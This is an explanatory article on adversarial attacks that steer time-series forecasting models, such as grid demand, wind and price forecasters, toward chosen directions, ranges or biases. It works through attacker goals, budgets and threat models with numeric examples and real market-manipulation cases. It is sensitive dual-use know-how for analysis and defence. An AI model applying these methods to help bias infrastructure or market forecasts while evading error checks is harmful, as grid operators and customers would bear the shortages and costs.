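# Attacks that steer forecasting models toward a chosen prediction or a systematic bias

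## How forecasting models work and where an attacker can touch them

A forecasting model estimates future values of a quantity from past ones. Grid operators use them to plan for tomorrow's electricity demand, wind farms to estimate their output, retailers to order stock, and weather services to predict temperature and rain. These models use data from instruments, markets and other organisations, so an attacker who alters that data can change the forecast.

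Such deliberate changes are studied in adversarial machine learning, the field concerned with attacks on systems that learn from data. Many attacks in that field are untargeted, meaning the attacker tries to make the model's error as large as possible in either direction. In a steering attack, the attacker may instead try to push the forecast as high or as low as possible, make it wrong but keep it within a certain range, or bring it as close as possible to a series of values chosen beforehand. Someone will probably investigate a demand forecast that swings at random, but one that runs a few percent low every evening looks much like an ordinary forecast, and an operator who trusts it may repeatedly start too few power stations.

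### Windows, horizons and kinds of forecast

A time series is a list of measurements in the order in which they occurred, such as hourly electricity demand or daily share prices. Forecasting works because each value tends to depend on the ones before it, which statisticians call autocorrelation. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Time-Series Forecasting in 10 Years*, set the task out in the usual way. In slightly different symbols, at time t the model f reads the last L values of the series and returns estimates of the next H:

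ŷ(t+1), …, ŷ(t+H) = f( x(t−L+1), …, x(t) )

A forecasting model reads a stretch of past values, called the input window, and predicts a stretch of future values, called the horizon. A day-ahead demand model might read the last 168 hours and predict the next 24. In live use the window usually rolls, with each new reading replacing the oldest. Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) run a household-electricity forecaster this way in *INTARG*. If the 168-hour model forecasts every hour, one false reading is an input to 168 forecasts before it leaves the window.

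A one-step model predicts only the next value. *Continuous Horizon Forecasting* (2026) classifies the ways to forecast further ahead. A recursive forecaster runs a one-step model repeatedly, feeding each prediction back in as if it were data, so its errors accumulate. If the one-step rule is "0.9 times the last value", an attacker who adds 10 to the last reading adds 9 to the first forecast, 8.1 to the second and about 7.3 to the third. The effect shrinks in this example, but it would grow with a multiplier above 1. A multi-step forecaster outputs the whole horizon in one pass, so no prediction feeds the next. Another option is to train a separate model for each future step.

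Most current neural forecasters predict all future time steps in one pass. *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (2026), a survey of lightweight long-range models, finds that almost all of the models it covers do this. The meaning of "direct" forecasting varies between papers. In *Continuous Horizon Forecasting* it means using one model per step, while in the survey by Wang and colleagues it means a single pass.

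A point forecast gives one number for each future step, while a probabilistic forecast gives a distribution over the possible values. The distribution is often summarized as a prediction interval, a lower and an upper limit that should contain the true value with a stated probability, such as 90%. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues have a model estimate the two limits, measure how far the true values in held-back data fall outside them, and adjust the limits accordingly. An attacker can change more in a distribution than in a point forecast, including its centre, its width and the probability of some event. A distribution is also harder to check, because one outcome outside a 90% interval is only weak evidence of a problem, and it takes a series of outcomes to show that the stated probabilities are wrong.

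### From a reading to a decision

*Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Tan and Zhang, 2019) traces the data used in electricity load forecasting from its sources to the decisions it informs. The grid operator keeps records of past load (demand), takes temperatures from its own records or an outside weather service, and adds indicators such as the hour and the day of the week. The model uses these inputs to forecast load. The operator then uses the forecast to decide which power stations to start ahead of time (unit commitment) and how much each running station produces (economic dispatch).

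An attacker could introduce false or misleading values at several points on this path. They could tamper with a meter, a sensor, or the link that carries its readings. If the series is a market price, they could make a trade that puts a real but misleading price into the record. Chen and colleagues attacked through the outside weather service, reasoning that an operator can guard its own model but has to get its temperature data from someone else. In their simulations, changing temperatures by a few degrees was enough to raise operating costs and could lead to load shedding, where the operator cuts off some customers. An attacker might also gain access to the stored history from which the model learns, or to the model's own parameters.

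Data usually goes through a cleaning step between the source and the model, but that step may not remove false values. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues replace missing-value markers, convert everything to numbers, drop incomplete rows, and rescale each variable so that the smallest value in an initial stretch of data becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. These steps catch malformed data, but a reading of 21 degrees when the true temperature was 19 is well formed and passes. Catching it would take a plausibility check, which tests whether a reading fits its neighbours, the season or a second source.

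### The size of the change

A perturbation is the change an attacker makes to the model's input data. If x is the original input window and δ is the perturbation, the model receives x + δ. Without a limit on δ, anyone could ruin a forecast by replacing the whole window, so researchers restrict the attacker to a perturbation budget, often written as epsilon (ε).

Papers measure the budget in different ways. Suppose an attacker changes five hourly temperatures by 0, 0, +2, 0 and −1 degrees. The largest single change is 2 degrees, the total change is 3 degrees (ignoring signs), and the number of values changed is two. These are the L∞, L1 and L0 norms of δ. Chen and colleagues allow for all three (with the average change instead of the total) because different detection algorithms react to different things. Govindarajulu, Amballa and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Attacks on Timeseries Forecasting*,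 limit the largest single change. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues keep each change small and let the attacker change at most about a tenth of the time steps.

A cap on the largest change to any single value does not prevent a steady offset. For example, adding 1 degree to each of 24 hourly temperatures stays within a 1-degree cap, even though the total change is 24 degrees. A steady offset may be enough for an attacker who wants a high or low forecast.

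The meaning of epsilon also depends on the data's units. On data rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an epsilon of 0.05 is one twentieth of the variable's range, which is 2 degrees for an outdoor temperature running from −10 to 30 degrees. The budget is a proxy for the operator's plausibility checks. Govindarajulu and colleagues give that as a reason for wanting small changes, and they assume that the altered input stays within the range the model accepts. How well the budget matches a particular operator's checks has to be measured, and a strict check may catch an attack that needs a large epsilon.

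### What the attacker knows, and when the attack happens

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and can calculate how the forecast responds to a small change in any input. Few outsiders would have this access. According to the taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, researchers study the white-box case mainly to test a system against the worst adversary it could face.

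With black-box access, the attacker cannot see the model's parameters. Chen and colleagues consider two such attackers. The first has a dataset similar to the operator's and trains a surrogate model on it. This attacker uses full knowledge of the surrogate's parameters to compute a perturbation, then applies the same perturbation to the real model. The second has no such data but can query the real model a limited number of times, as a customer of a forecasting service might, and uses the answers to estimate how changing an input affects the forecast.

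A perturbation designed for a copy of a model, called a surrogate, often works on the original, because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar relationships. Research that NIST reviews links the success of such transfers to how vulnerable the target is and how complex the surrogate is, though most of that evidence comes from classifiers rather than forecasters.

The label "black-box" is also used loosely. The attackers in the load-forecasting study know which family of model the operator uses, such as a recurrent neural network. NIST has a middle category, grey-box, for attackers who know the architecture but not the parameters, or who hold data distributed like the training data. The attacker with the surrogate would fit fairly well there. A claim that an attack needs "no knowledge of the model" is therefore worth checking against what the attacker knew or had at the start.

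Attacks also differ in timing. A test-time attack changes the inputs to a finished model. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues use a strict definition, in which the attacker can alter incoming data but not the parameters, the training data or the anomaly detector. A training-time attack, or poisoning, changes the data the model learns from, so the model is already faulty when it goes into service. In some attacks, the attacker must do both, planting a pattern during training and setting it off with a matching pattern in later inputs.

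In forecasting, an attack on a model's inputs can also corrupt its training data. If an operator retrains the model on stored readings, a reading that someone falsified to mislead Tuesday's forecast later becomes training data.

### Measuring how wrong a forecast is, and which way

The error of a forecast is the forecast minus the actual value, so a positive error means that the forecast was too high. Many statisticians instead subtract the forecast from the actual value, and *Error measures*, a textbook chapter on demand forecasting, warns readers to settle the convention before they compare anything. The mean error is the average of the errors with their signs kept, and it measures bias. A systematic bias is a mean error that differs from zero over many forecasts. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared errors, and its square root, the root mean squared error (RMSE),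 is in the original units. Squaring removes the signs, so neither MSE nor RMSE can show whether forecasts tend to be too high or too low.

A simple identity links them, and *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) writes it out:

mean squared error = (mean error)² + variance of the errors

To see why, call the mean error b and write each error e as b + (e − b). Squaring and averaging gives b², plus the average of (e − b)², which is the variance, plus 2b times the average of (e − b). That last average is zero by the definition of a mean. (The variance here divides by the number of errors, n. With n − 1, which many programs use, the two sides no longer match exactly.)

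Consider two forecasts of the same four hours of demand, in megawatts.

| Hour | Actual | Forecast A | Error of A | Forecast B | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 55 | +5 | 55 | +5 |
| 2 | 54 | 55 | +1 | 55 | +1 |
| 3 | 60 | 64 | +4 | 56 | −4 |
| 4 | 52 | 54 | +2 | 50 | −2 |

The squared errors are 25, 1, 16 and 4 in both cases, so both forecasts have an MSE of 11.5 and an RMSE of about 3.4. Forecast A has a mean error of 3 and an error variance of 2.5, and the squared mean error plus the variance gives 9 + 2.5 = 11.5. Forecast B has a mean error of 0, so its error variance is 11.5. An engineer who looked only at RMSE would call them equally good, but A would lead the operator to buy 12 megawatt-hours too many over the four hours, while B's errors cancel. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) points out that RMSE is the standard deviation of the errors when the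 bias is zero.

Forecasts have some bias even when no one has attacked them. *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists, works through ten daily temperature forecasts with a mean error of 0.8 degrees and an MSE of 10. By the identity, bias accounts for 0.64 of that MSE and variance for the other 9.36. A biased forecast can also be more accurate than an unbiased one. In an example from *Error measures*, demand alternates between 10 and 12. A constant forecast of 11 is unbiased but misses by 1 every time, while a forecast that alternates with demand but is always 0.5 too low is biased and misses by only 0.5. A model trained to minimise absolute errors may also forecast systematically high or low, especially on count data or series with many zeros. So the useful figure for judging an attack is how much the mean error changed from its value before the attack.

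A mean error near zero can also hide systematic errors. *Varda-single-1.0* (2026), which presents a 1-kilometre weather model for Switzerland, uses this identity to split its errors into "systematic" and "random" parts, but cautions that the random part may contain systematic errors that appear only when the errors are sorted, for example by time of day or terrain. An attacker who pushed a forecast up by 3 in the daytime and down by 3 at night would leave the overall mean error unchanged and affect only the variance.

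### Why image attacks do not carry over directly

Much of the vocabulary above comes from research on image classifiers, where a targeted attack makes the model choose one particular wrong class and an untargeted attack makes it choose any wrong class. Govindarajulu and colleagues argue that these definitions do not apply to forecasting, and they are right, because a forecaster outputs a number rather than a class. Almost every forecast is slightly wrong even without an attack, and an attack can shift it by a little or a lot. The attacker therefore has to specify a direction, range or set of values to aim for, and researchers have to decide how large a shift counts as success.

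The other difference favours the defender. An operator can compare a forecast of tomorrow's demand with the actual demand once it is known, whereas nobody may ever check the label that a classifier gives to a photograph. *Error measures* describes a common test for bias called the tracking signal, which is the running sum of the errors divided by their mean absolute size. A signal that repeatedly goes above 4 or below −4 counts as evidence of bias. Forecast A in the table reaches 4 after four hours (12 divided by 3), whereas forecast B stands at 0.

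Comparing the forecast with the later measurement comes too late to prevent the first bad decision, because the power stations have already started or stayed off. The comparison also depends on that measurement being accurate. According to *Forecast verification*, forecasters mostly ignore errors in their observations, which does little harm when those errors are much smaller than the forecast's own. If an attacker falsifies an outside temperature feed but not the demand meters, the operator's records will show the bias. An attacker who controls the meters can falsify both the forecast's input and the measurement that would later expose the bias.

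## What the attacker asks for: large errors, a direction, a range or an exact future

An attacker who can alter some of a model's inputs must also choose what forecast to aim for. Researchers write this aim as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker looks for the perturbation δ, within the budget ε, that maximises or minimises some quantity. In the formulas below, f(x + δ) is the forecast after the attack, y is the series of true future values, and L is a loss, usually the mean squared error, that measures the difference between two series.

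### Four goals

An untargeted attacker wants the forecast to be as far from the truth as the budget allows:

maximise L( f(x + δ), y ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The squared loss is the same for an error of +60 and an error of −60, so this attacker takes whichever is easier to reach. A directional attacker ignores the truth and pushes the forecast one way, where f_h is the forecast for step h of the horizon:

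maximise (or minimise) f_1(x + δ) + … + f_H(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A bounded attacker wants a large error too, but only inside a range with lower limits a_h and upper limits b_h:

maximise L( f(x + δ), y ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and a_h ≤ f_h(x + δ) ≤ b_h for every step h

An exact-target attacker writes down a series y* and brings the forecast as close to it as possible:

minimise L( f(x + δ), y* ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

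Suppose a model forecasts 1,000 MW for an hour in which demand will be 990 MW, and the attacker can move that forecast by up to 50 MW either way. An untargeted attacker moves it to 1,050, where the error is 60 MW, rather than to 950, where it is 40 MW. A directional attacker who wants low forecasts moves it to 950 even though the error is smaller. A bounded attacker with a range of 980 to 1,030 chooses 1,030. An exact-target attacker who wants 1,020 moves it to 1,020.

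The division into untargeted, bounded and exact-target attacks comes from Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, who call the last two "semi-targeted" and "targeted". They added the middle category because an untargeted attacker can't control how bad the forecast becomes, and an absurd forecast is easy to spot. Their semi-targeted attack allows any constraint on the output, and they give a one-way push as an example. The directional attack is better kept separate, since it needs neither a range nor knowledge of the true values. A range also doesn't guarantee a direction. If the whole range lies above the true values, every successful attack makes the forecast too high, but if the range extends both above and below them, the attack may push one forecast up and the next one down.

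In the same year, Govindarajulu and colleagues divided the goals differently, into direction, amplitude and time window. Their formulas turn all three into exact-target problems, because the attacker builds a target from the model's own forecast and then minimises the distance to it. For an upward attack, the target is the forecast plus its absolute value, which doubles any positive forecast. For a downward attack, it is the forecast minus its absolute value, which turns any positive forecast into zero. For an amplitude attack, the target is the forecast cut off at a threshold, which would hide a coming peak. This resembles the bounded attack, except that the attacker tries to match the clipped forecast and gains nothing from a larger error. The time-window attack applies a direction or amplitude attack to a chosen stretch of the horizon.

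An attacker may also want to change a weather forecast only in certain places. *FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) adopts the three categories of Heinrich and colleagues and uses a target map that equals the original forecast everywhere except at the chosen locations. It therefore scores separately how close the forecast comes to the target inside the chosen area and how little it changes outside.

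Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, give a compact recipe for writing targets. If ŷ_h is the original forecast for step h, the target is

y*_h = a · ŷ_h + c_h

A positive value of a stretches or shrinks the forecast, and a negative value turns it upside down. When a is 1, a c_h that grows steadily with h adds a drift, and a c_h that is nonzero at only a few steps shifts just those steps. The researchers choose targets related to the original forecast because they think real attackers would often want subtle, systematic deviations that are hard to notice but add up.

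*Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models* (Alfeld, Zhu and Barford, 2016) had already distinguished "attractive" attacks, which pull a forecast towards a chosen series, from "repulsive" ones, which push it away from the original forecast or another reference point. The attractive attacker minimises the distance to the target plus a penalty for making the changes, and can weight the steps unequally, for example by making Friday count twice as much as Wednesday. Some targets remain out of reach however much the attacker changes the inputs, because the model cannot produce them. The attractive attack came seven years before the work that Govindarajulu and colleagues described as the "first notion" of targeted attacks on forecasting. The 2016 attacker changes the values that a trained model reads and leaves its training alone, so the word "poisoning" in the title is misleading by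 today's usage.

### The same budget spent two ways

A linear model makes the difference between an untargeted and a directional attack easy to calculate. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so a perturbation moves the forecast by w_1δ_1 + w_2δ_2 + … and so on. If the attacker may change each input by at most ε, each term reaches its maximum, ε|w_i|, when δ_i equals ε with the same sign as the weight. The largest possible shift in either direction is therefore

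s = ε × ( |w_1| + |w_2| + … )

For example, a demand model might weight the last three readings by 0.7, −0.2 and 0.1, latest first, and the attacker might be able to change each reading by at most 50 MW. The absolute values of the weights sum to 1, so the largest possible shift in the forecast, s, is 50 MW. To raise the forecast by that much, the attacker adds 50 MW to the latest and oldest readings and subtracts 50 MW from the middle one. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) uses the general rule that the largest shift equals the limit times the "dual norm" of the weights, a measure of their size that depends on how the limit is defined. If the 50 MW limit applied to the total change instead, the dual norm would be the largest absolute weight, 0.7. The attacker would then put the whole change on the latest reading and move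 the forecast by 35 MW.

Both attackers can shift the forecast by the full s. Let e be the forecast's error without the attack. An upward directional attack always changes the error to e + s. The untargeted attack pushes the error further from zero, so with s = 50, an error of +30 becomes +80 and an error of −30 becomes −80. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation* (2024) gives the resulting worst squared error as (|e| + s)². *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022) derives the perturbation itself, which carries the sign of e. When e is zero, either sign works equally well.

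Now suppose that the model's errors are unbiased and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 MW, and that s is 50 MW. The average absolute size of such errors is about 79.8 MW. Under the untargeted attack the mean squared error is

100² + 2 × 50 × 79.8 + 50² ≈ 20,480

so the RMSE is about 143 MW. Positive and negative errors are equally common and grow by the same amount, so the mean error stays at 0. Under the directional attack the middle term disappears, because the average of e, with its sign, is zero. The mean squared error is 100² + 50² = 12,500, the RMSE is about 112 MW, and the mean error is 50 MW.

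The 143 MW figure assumes that the untargeted attacker knows the sign of every error in advance, which would require knowing the future better than the model does. Researchers therefore use a substitute for the true values. Zhang and colleagues use the model's original forecast. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) uses a reference load that the attacker estimates from historical profiles or a surrogate model. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026) uses the original forecast plus a little random noise.

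The noise gives an attack that follows the slope of the squared error a slope to start from. If the stand-in is exactly the original forecast, the error and its slope both start at zero. In a linear model with a single output, the sign of the noise then determines whether the attack raises or lowers the forecast, so the direction is effectively a coin toss for each forecast. A coin-toss attack on the 100 MW model gives the same RMSE as the directional attack.

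| Attack on the 100 MW model (s = 50 MW) | RMSE (MW) | Mean error (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 |
| Untargeted, with the truth known | 143 | 0 |
| Untargeted, with the direction left to chance | 112 | 0 |
| Directional, upward | 112 | +50 |

Ranked by RMSE, the directional attack would be at or near the bottom of these attacks, but an operator who bought the amount forecast would buy, on average, 1,200 megawatt-hours too much each day. The upward attack would make about 40% of the individual forecasts more accurate, because any forecast that was more than 25 MW too low moves closer to the truth.

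Accuracy scores understate steering, especially when the attack is small. The directional attack adds only s² to the mean squared error, so with s at 10 MW the RMSE rises from 100 to 100.5 MW, while the mean error goes from 0 to 10 MW.

The two kinds of attack are harder to tell apart if the model is already biased. If the 100 MW model forecast 20 MW too high on average, more of its errors would be positive than negative, and an untargeted attacker who knew the true values would raise the mean error to about 28 MW without trying to. A defender therefore can't conclude from a growing bias alone that the attacker intended it.

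Neural models show some evidence of the same pattern. Govindarajulu and colleagues compared the distribution of error sizes before and after attacks on a model of Google's share price. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for those that do not overlap. With the same budget, the untargeted attack scored 0.96 and the upward attack 0.68. A projected-gradient version of the amplitude attack, which improves the perturbation over many small steps, scored 0.11. They concluded that steering attacks are harder to detect. That seems right for the amplitude attack, but 0.68 is still a large difference. The comparison also used only RMSE. Their plots show the whole forecast moving up, so checking the mean error might have caught the upward attack quite easily.

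Some steering attacks would pass that check too, like the earlier example of a forecast pushed up by day and down by night. Kortmann and Cramer attacked forecasts of electricity prices that factories might use to schedule production for cheap hours. Their target mirrors each day's price forecast around its mean μ and triples the swings:

y*_h = μ − 3 × ( ŷ_h − μ )

If the mean is 80 euros per megawatt-hour, an hour forecast at 100 gets a target of 20, and an hour forecast at 60 gets a target of 140. The target makes expensive hours look cheap and cheap hours look expensive, but it has the same daily mean as the original forecast, so an attack that hit it exactly would add no mean error. In tests, this attack produced a smaller mean squared error and a smaller mean absolute error than the untargeted one. The effect on production schedules depended on the direction of the changes as well as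 their size, although with small perturbations flexible scheduling kept about 90% of its financial advantage over steady production. To detect a mirror attack from the errors, an operator would have to compare those in hours forecast as cheap with those in hours forecast as expensive.

### One forecast or a long run

The formulas above each describe one forecast. An attacker might want to change only one, for example to create a false peak on the afternoon of a large trade, or might want every forecast for months to run slightly high. Pushing one hourly forecast up by 50 MW changes the mean error over a 30-day month by about 0.07 MW, too little to notice, so the mean error is a useful measure only for long-run attacks.

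Attacks also differ in what the attacker can do, because several forecasts can use the same reading. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, note that most attacks compute a separate perturbation for each input window. Such an attack may require the 3 p.m. reading to be too high for one forecast and too low for the next. A real attacker who falsifies a stored reading can give it only one false value.

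In the small model with weights of 0.7, −0.2 and 0.1, the attacker can raise one forecast by the full 50 MW by changing three consecutive readings by +50, −50 and +50 MW. Those readings also enter the neighbouring forecasts. If the attacker falsifies each reading as it arrives, the five forecasts that use any of them change by +35, −45, +50, −15 and +5 MW. The attacker wanted only the middle change, and the other four are side effects that could reveal the attack.

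For a lasting bias, the attacker does better to add 50 MW to every reading, which raises each forecast by 50 × (0.7 − 0.2 + 0.1) = 30 MW. No other pattern within the same limit gives a higher long-run average, because each reading is eventually multiplied by every weight. An attacker can therefore add at most ε times the sum of the signed weights to the long-run mean error of a one-step linear forecast, here 30 MW, but can add up to 50 MW to any single forecast. The 100 MW example in the table assumes the attacker can choose a new perturbation for each forecast. That holds if every forecast has its own inputs, such as a temperature prediction for that particular hour. It also holds for a directional attack, though not for an untargeted one, if all the weights have the same sign.

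Having to choose a single false value for each reading probably hurts untargeted attackers more than directional ones. A directional attacker pushes every forecast the same way, whereas an untargeted attacker may need to raise one forecast and lower the next, depending on the error each already has. Su and colleagues tested untargeted attacks under this restriction. Older methods produce conflicting values for the same reading, so the researchers had them pick one at random. With changes of up to 10% per reading, those methods raised the mean squared error on a dataset of electricity transformer readings by between about 1% and 6%, averaged over four neural models. Their own method, which adds up the effect of each reading on all the forecasts that use it, raised the error by about 11%. They did not test directional attacks, so only the linear calculation supports the idea that the restriction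 hurts those attacks less.

An attacker may also want successive forecasts to follow a chosen path that changes over time. In Chen and Zhu's *Optimal Attack Against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment* (2020), the attacker tries to do this with as little manipulation as possible. An attacker who can alter the training data may not have to keep intervening. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) describes attacks that raise a random share of past load values by some percentage, which often makes models trained on the altered data overestimate demand.

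### What papers mean by "targeted"

The word "targeted" in a title or abstract does not reliably indicate the attacker's goal. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) call their attack targeted, but its target is random noise and they measure its success by how much the forecast error grows. The attack uses the formula of an exact-target attack for an untargeted purpose, since the noise is just one example of a bad forecast and any other would have worked as the target.

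Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fre-CW*, are closer to the strict meaning because they measure the distance between the attacked forecast and a chosen series. Their target is y + 0.1|y|, which is above y wherever y isn't zero. Their data are normalised so that zero is roughly the average, which puts the target far above y at the extremes and almost level with it on ordinary days. They write that the altered input is "intended to worsen the output of the forecasting model", but moving the forecast toward this target may not make it worse.

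On one dataset, the average distance between the forecast and the target was 0.420 before the attack and 0.340 after it. The large starting distance suggests that the target was built from the true future values, since a target within 10% of the model's own forecast would have started much closer. If so, the attack pulled the forecast towards a series only slightly above the truth and may have made some forecasts more accurate. It would also have used the true future values, which a real attacker would have to estimate.

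Other papers use "targeted" to describe when an attack happens. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues recognise steering and systematic bias as distinct goals, but their attack is untargeted in that sense. Its "targets" are a small set of time steps where changes should do the most damage.

A directional formula can also serve an untargeted attack. Su and colleagues describe an earlier method, ADJM, that maximises or minimises the forecast itself, as a directional attacker would. But it uses a classifier to choose, for each input window, the direction that should produce the larger error. Over many forecasts, the upward and downward shifts may cancel out, leaving the forecasts inaccurate but with no particular bias.

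## Who gains from a forecast that is wrong in a chosen way, and what access they need

Security researchers use a threat model to describe who might want to attack a system and whether they could, which a formula for a steering attack does not specify. Chen and Zhu define theirs by the attacker's knowledge, goal and action. It helps to divide the action into capability (which data or events the attacker can change, and when) and constraints (how much the attacker can spend and how much risk of discovery they will accept).

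### When steering is a credible aim

Steering a forecast makes sense when the attacker's gain depends on the direction of the error. Suppose a trader earns €100 for every megawatt that an attack adds to a demand forecast, and loses €100 for every megawatt it removes. Raising the forecast by 50 MW earns €5,000 each time, while moving it 50 MW in a random direction earns nothing on average. Someone must also act on the forecast before the actual value is known, and the gain must exceed the cost of the manipulation.

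Some attackers would be satisfied with any large error. An extortionist might only want to show that the forecasts can fail, and a rival forecasting company might only want customers to lose faith in them. A trader with options that pay out when a price moves sharply either way would not care about the direction of the error. A trader who could predict which way an untargeted attack would push each forecast could also bet accordingly, though choosing the direction would then be simpler.

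### Traders

Alfeld and colleagues consider a trader in a market, such as the one for natural gas, who benefits if other people's forecasts move in a particular direction. The trader knows the forecaster's model and has limited influence over its inputs. Making a few trades may be enough to exert that influence.

Two Norwegian day traders, working separately, steered a trading robot's prices for profit in 2007 and 2008. According to the Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment in the case, *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), the robot belonged to the brokerage Timber Hill. It offered to buy and sell thinly traded shares and earned the difference between its two prices. Both men noticed that it moved its prices after every trade, however small. They bought a fairly large block of shares, then made several small purchases, and the robot raised both prices after each one. Once its buying price was high enough,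 they sold everything back to it. They also did the reverse, pushing the price down with small sales. The charges covered 72 episodes, most of them profitable, with gross gains of about 243,000 kroner for one man and 156,000 for the other.

Neither man had the robot's code, so this was a black-box attack. They learned how the robot behaved by watching its responses, and they used real trades, on which they sometimes lost money. They needed to sell for more than they had paid, so random jumps in the robot's prices would have been little use to them. The leading opinion found that their conduct fitted the legal definition of market manipulation but concluded, with some doubt, that they should go free, partly because they had traded openly and given no false information. The robot set prices rather than forecasting them, but it treated each small trade as evidence about the right price, and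 a model that predicts from recent trades has the same weakness.

Spoofing uses orders instead of trades. A spoofer places bids or offers while intending to cancel them before anyone accepts, so that other traders see demand or supply that does not exist. The US Department of Justice's *High-Frequency Trader Convicted of Disrupting Commodity Futures Market* reports that a Chicago jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia of spoofing and commodities fraud in 2015. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2017) puts his alleged profit at about $1.4 million over three months in 2011, from buying low and selling high in a market that the orders had distorted. A spoofer has to push the market in a chosen direction, for the same reason as in the Norwegian scheme. Many trading programs read the order book, but the conviction concerned a distorted market and does not show that the orders misled any particular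 forecasting model.

### Firms that report their own figures

Some firms supply forecasts that others use for planning. British power stations tell the electricity system operator how much they expect to generate. Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, decided in *Finding InterGen has breached Article 5* that the generating company InterGen misrepresented its best estimate of that output on four days in October and November 2016. Staff falsely claimed that some stations would not be running during the evening peak, according to The Energyst's *InterGen to pay £37m for market abuse*. The operator then paid high prices for the stations to generate in those hours, and Ofgem found that InterGen made £12.8 million from the manipulation.

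The false estimates had to be too low. If InterGen had overstated its output, the operator would have thought it had enough power and would have had less reason to pay extra. The company altered records without changing anything at its power stations. It did not need to know how any model worked, because it was responsible for making the forecast it falsified.

A firm can also change what it actually does, so that accurate records produce a wrong forecast. In *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) describes how a paper mill in Rumford, Maine, did this. New England's grid operator was paying customers to use less electricity than their baseline, a simple forecast of what they would have used without the payment. The mill used about 95 MW and normally generated almost all of it on site. During the five days in July 2007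 that set its baseline, it generated 30 to 40 MW less and bought the missing power from the grid, at an extra cost of $120,000. It then resumed normal generation and claimed payment for a reduction in demand.

The baseline stayed the same as long as the operator accepted the mill's daily offers to reduce its load, so the mill's consultant kept making offers, nearly always at the lowest permitted price. Five days of unusual behaviour biased the estimate for more than six months. Customers in New England paid about $3.3 million for reductions that never happened, and the mill received $2.8 million of it. The mill's owner admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied fraud. It agreed to repay the $2.8 million and pay a $10 million penalty, but FERC accepted about $3 million in total because the owner was bankrupt. FERC also found that Lincoln, another company in the programme, had inflated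 its baseline in the same way by cutting about 3 MW of generation, at a cost of $10,000.

The Rumford scheme worked much like a training-time attack, although the baseline came from a simple calculation and not a trained model. Random changes to the mill's load would have been as likely to lower the baseline as to raise it, and a lower baseline would have reduced or eliminated the payments. A check for false meter readings would not have caught the scheme, because the readings were accurate.

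### Changing the world or changing the record

How visible an attack is depends partly on whether the attacker alters a quantity or only the record of it. Chen and Zhu's attacker alters the quantity. In one of their simulations, 50% of each value carries over to the next step, but the forecaster's model uses 60%. If the attacker raises today's value by 1, the forecast for tomorrow rises by 0.6 and tomorrow's actual value rises by 0.5, so the forecast error changes by only 0.1.

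If the attacker falsified today's reading instead, the forecast would rise by the same 0.6 but tomorrow's actual value would not change, so the error would change by the full 0.6. An operator who monitors forecast errors would be much more likely to notice the false reading than the real change.

An accurate high forecast may be enough for a trader who only wants others to expect high prices. An attacker who needs the forecast to be wrong has to undo the real change after it has entered the model's data. The Rumford mill did this by returning its generator to normal operation.

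### Saboteurs

A saboteur wants to cause damage and may not expect to make money. To cause a power shortage, the saboteur must make the demand forecast too low, or the wind forecast too high, by more than the operator's reserve generating capacity.

The demand model from the previous section has errors that average zero, with a standard deviation of 100 MW. Suppose the operator holds 150 MW in reserve.

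| Attack on the demand forecast | Hours in which demand exceeds forecast plus reserve |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7% |
| 50 MW in a random direction | 9.1% |
| 50 MW down every time | 15.9% |

The random attack raises the risk, but half of its effort makes forecasts too high, which leaves the operator with a surplus. Surpluses also cost money, though usually a different amount from shortages. An untargeted attacker who somehow knew the sign of every error in advance would also reach 15.9%.

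To cause a false alarm, an attacker pushes the forecast in the opposite direction. They might raise a demand forecast enough to trigger emergency measures, or alter satellite data so that a storm appears in a weather forecast. Random errors would seldom produce an alarm at the place and time the attacker wants.

Saboteurs would usually have to falsify data, such as the outside temperature feed in the load-forecasting attack by Chen, Tan and Zhang, because changing real demand across a region would require controlling a great many appliances. Unlike a trader, who has to stay hidden to repeat the attack, a saboteur may need to succeed only once and may not mind if the operator finds the false data the next day.

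### People who control a data source

Wind power models often use public weather data, which hackers could corrupt, and Heinrich and colleagues also worry that attackers could sell tampered data through future energy data markets. A government that runs a weather service, or an employee who can edit its database, would not need to break in. Either could change the live readings, the stored history and the later measurements that customers use to check their forecasts. Making the data generally unreliable would gain them little, because customers would notice and look for another supplier. A small error in one direction could last much longer, and might, for example, lead a neighbouring country to store too little gas for the winter.

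No confirmed case of this kind has come to light, but a mistake in Britain gives some idea of the influence such a source can have. Between November 2015 and January 2016 National Grid, which then ran the electricity system, caused wrong figures for the country's spare generating capacity to appear on a public data platform. Market participants had little reason to doubt an official figure, and Ofgem found clear evidence that the wrong figures gave the market false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price.

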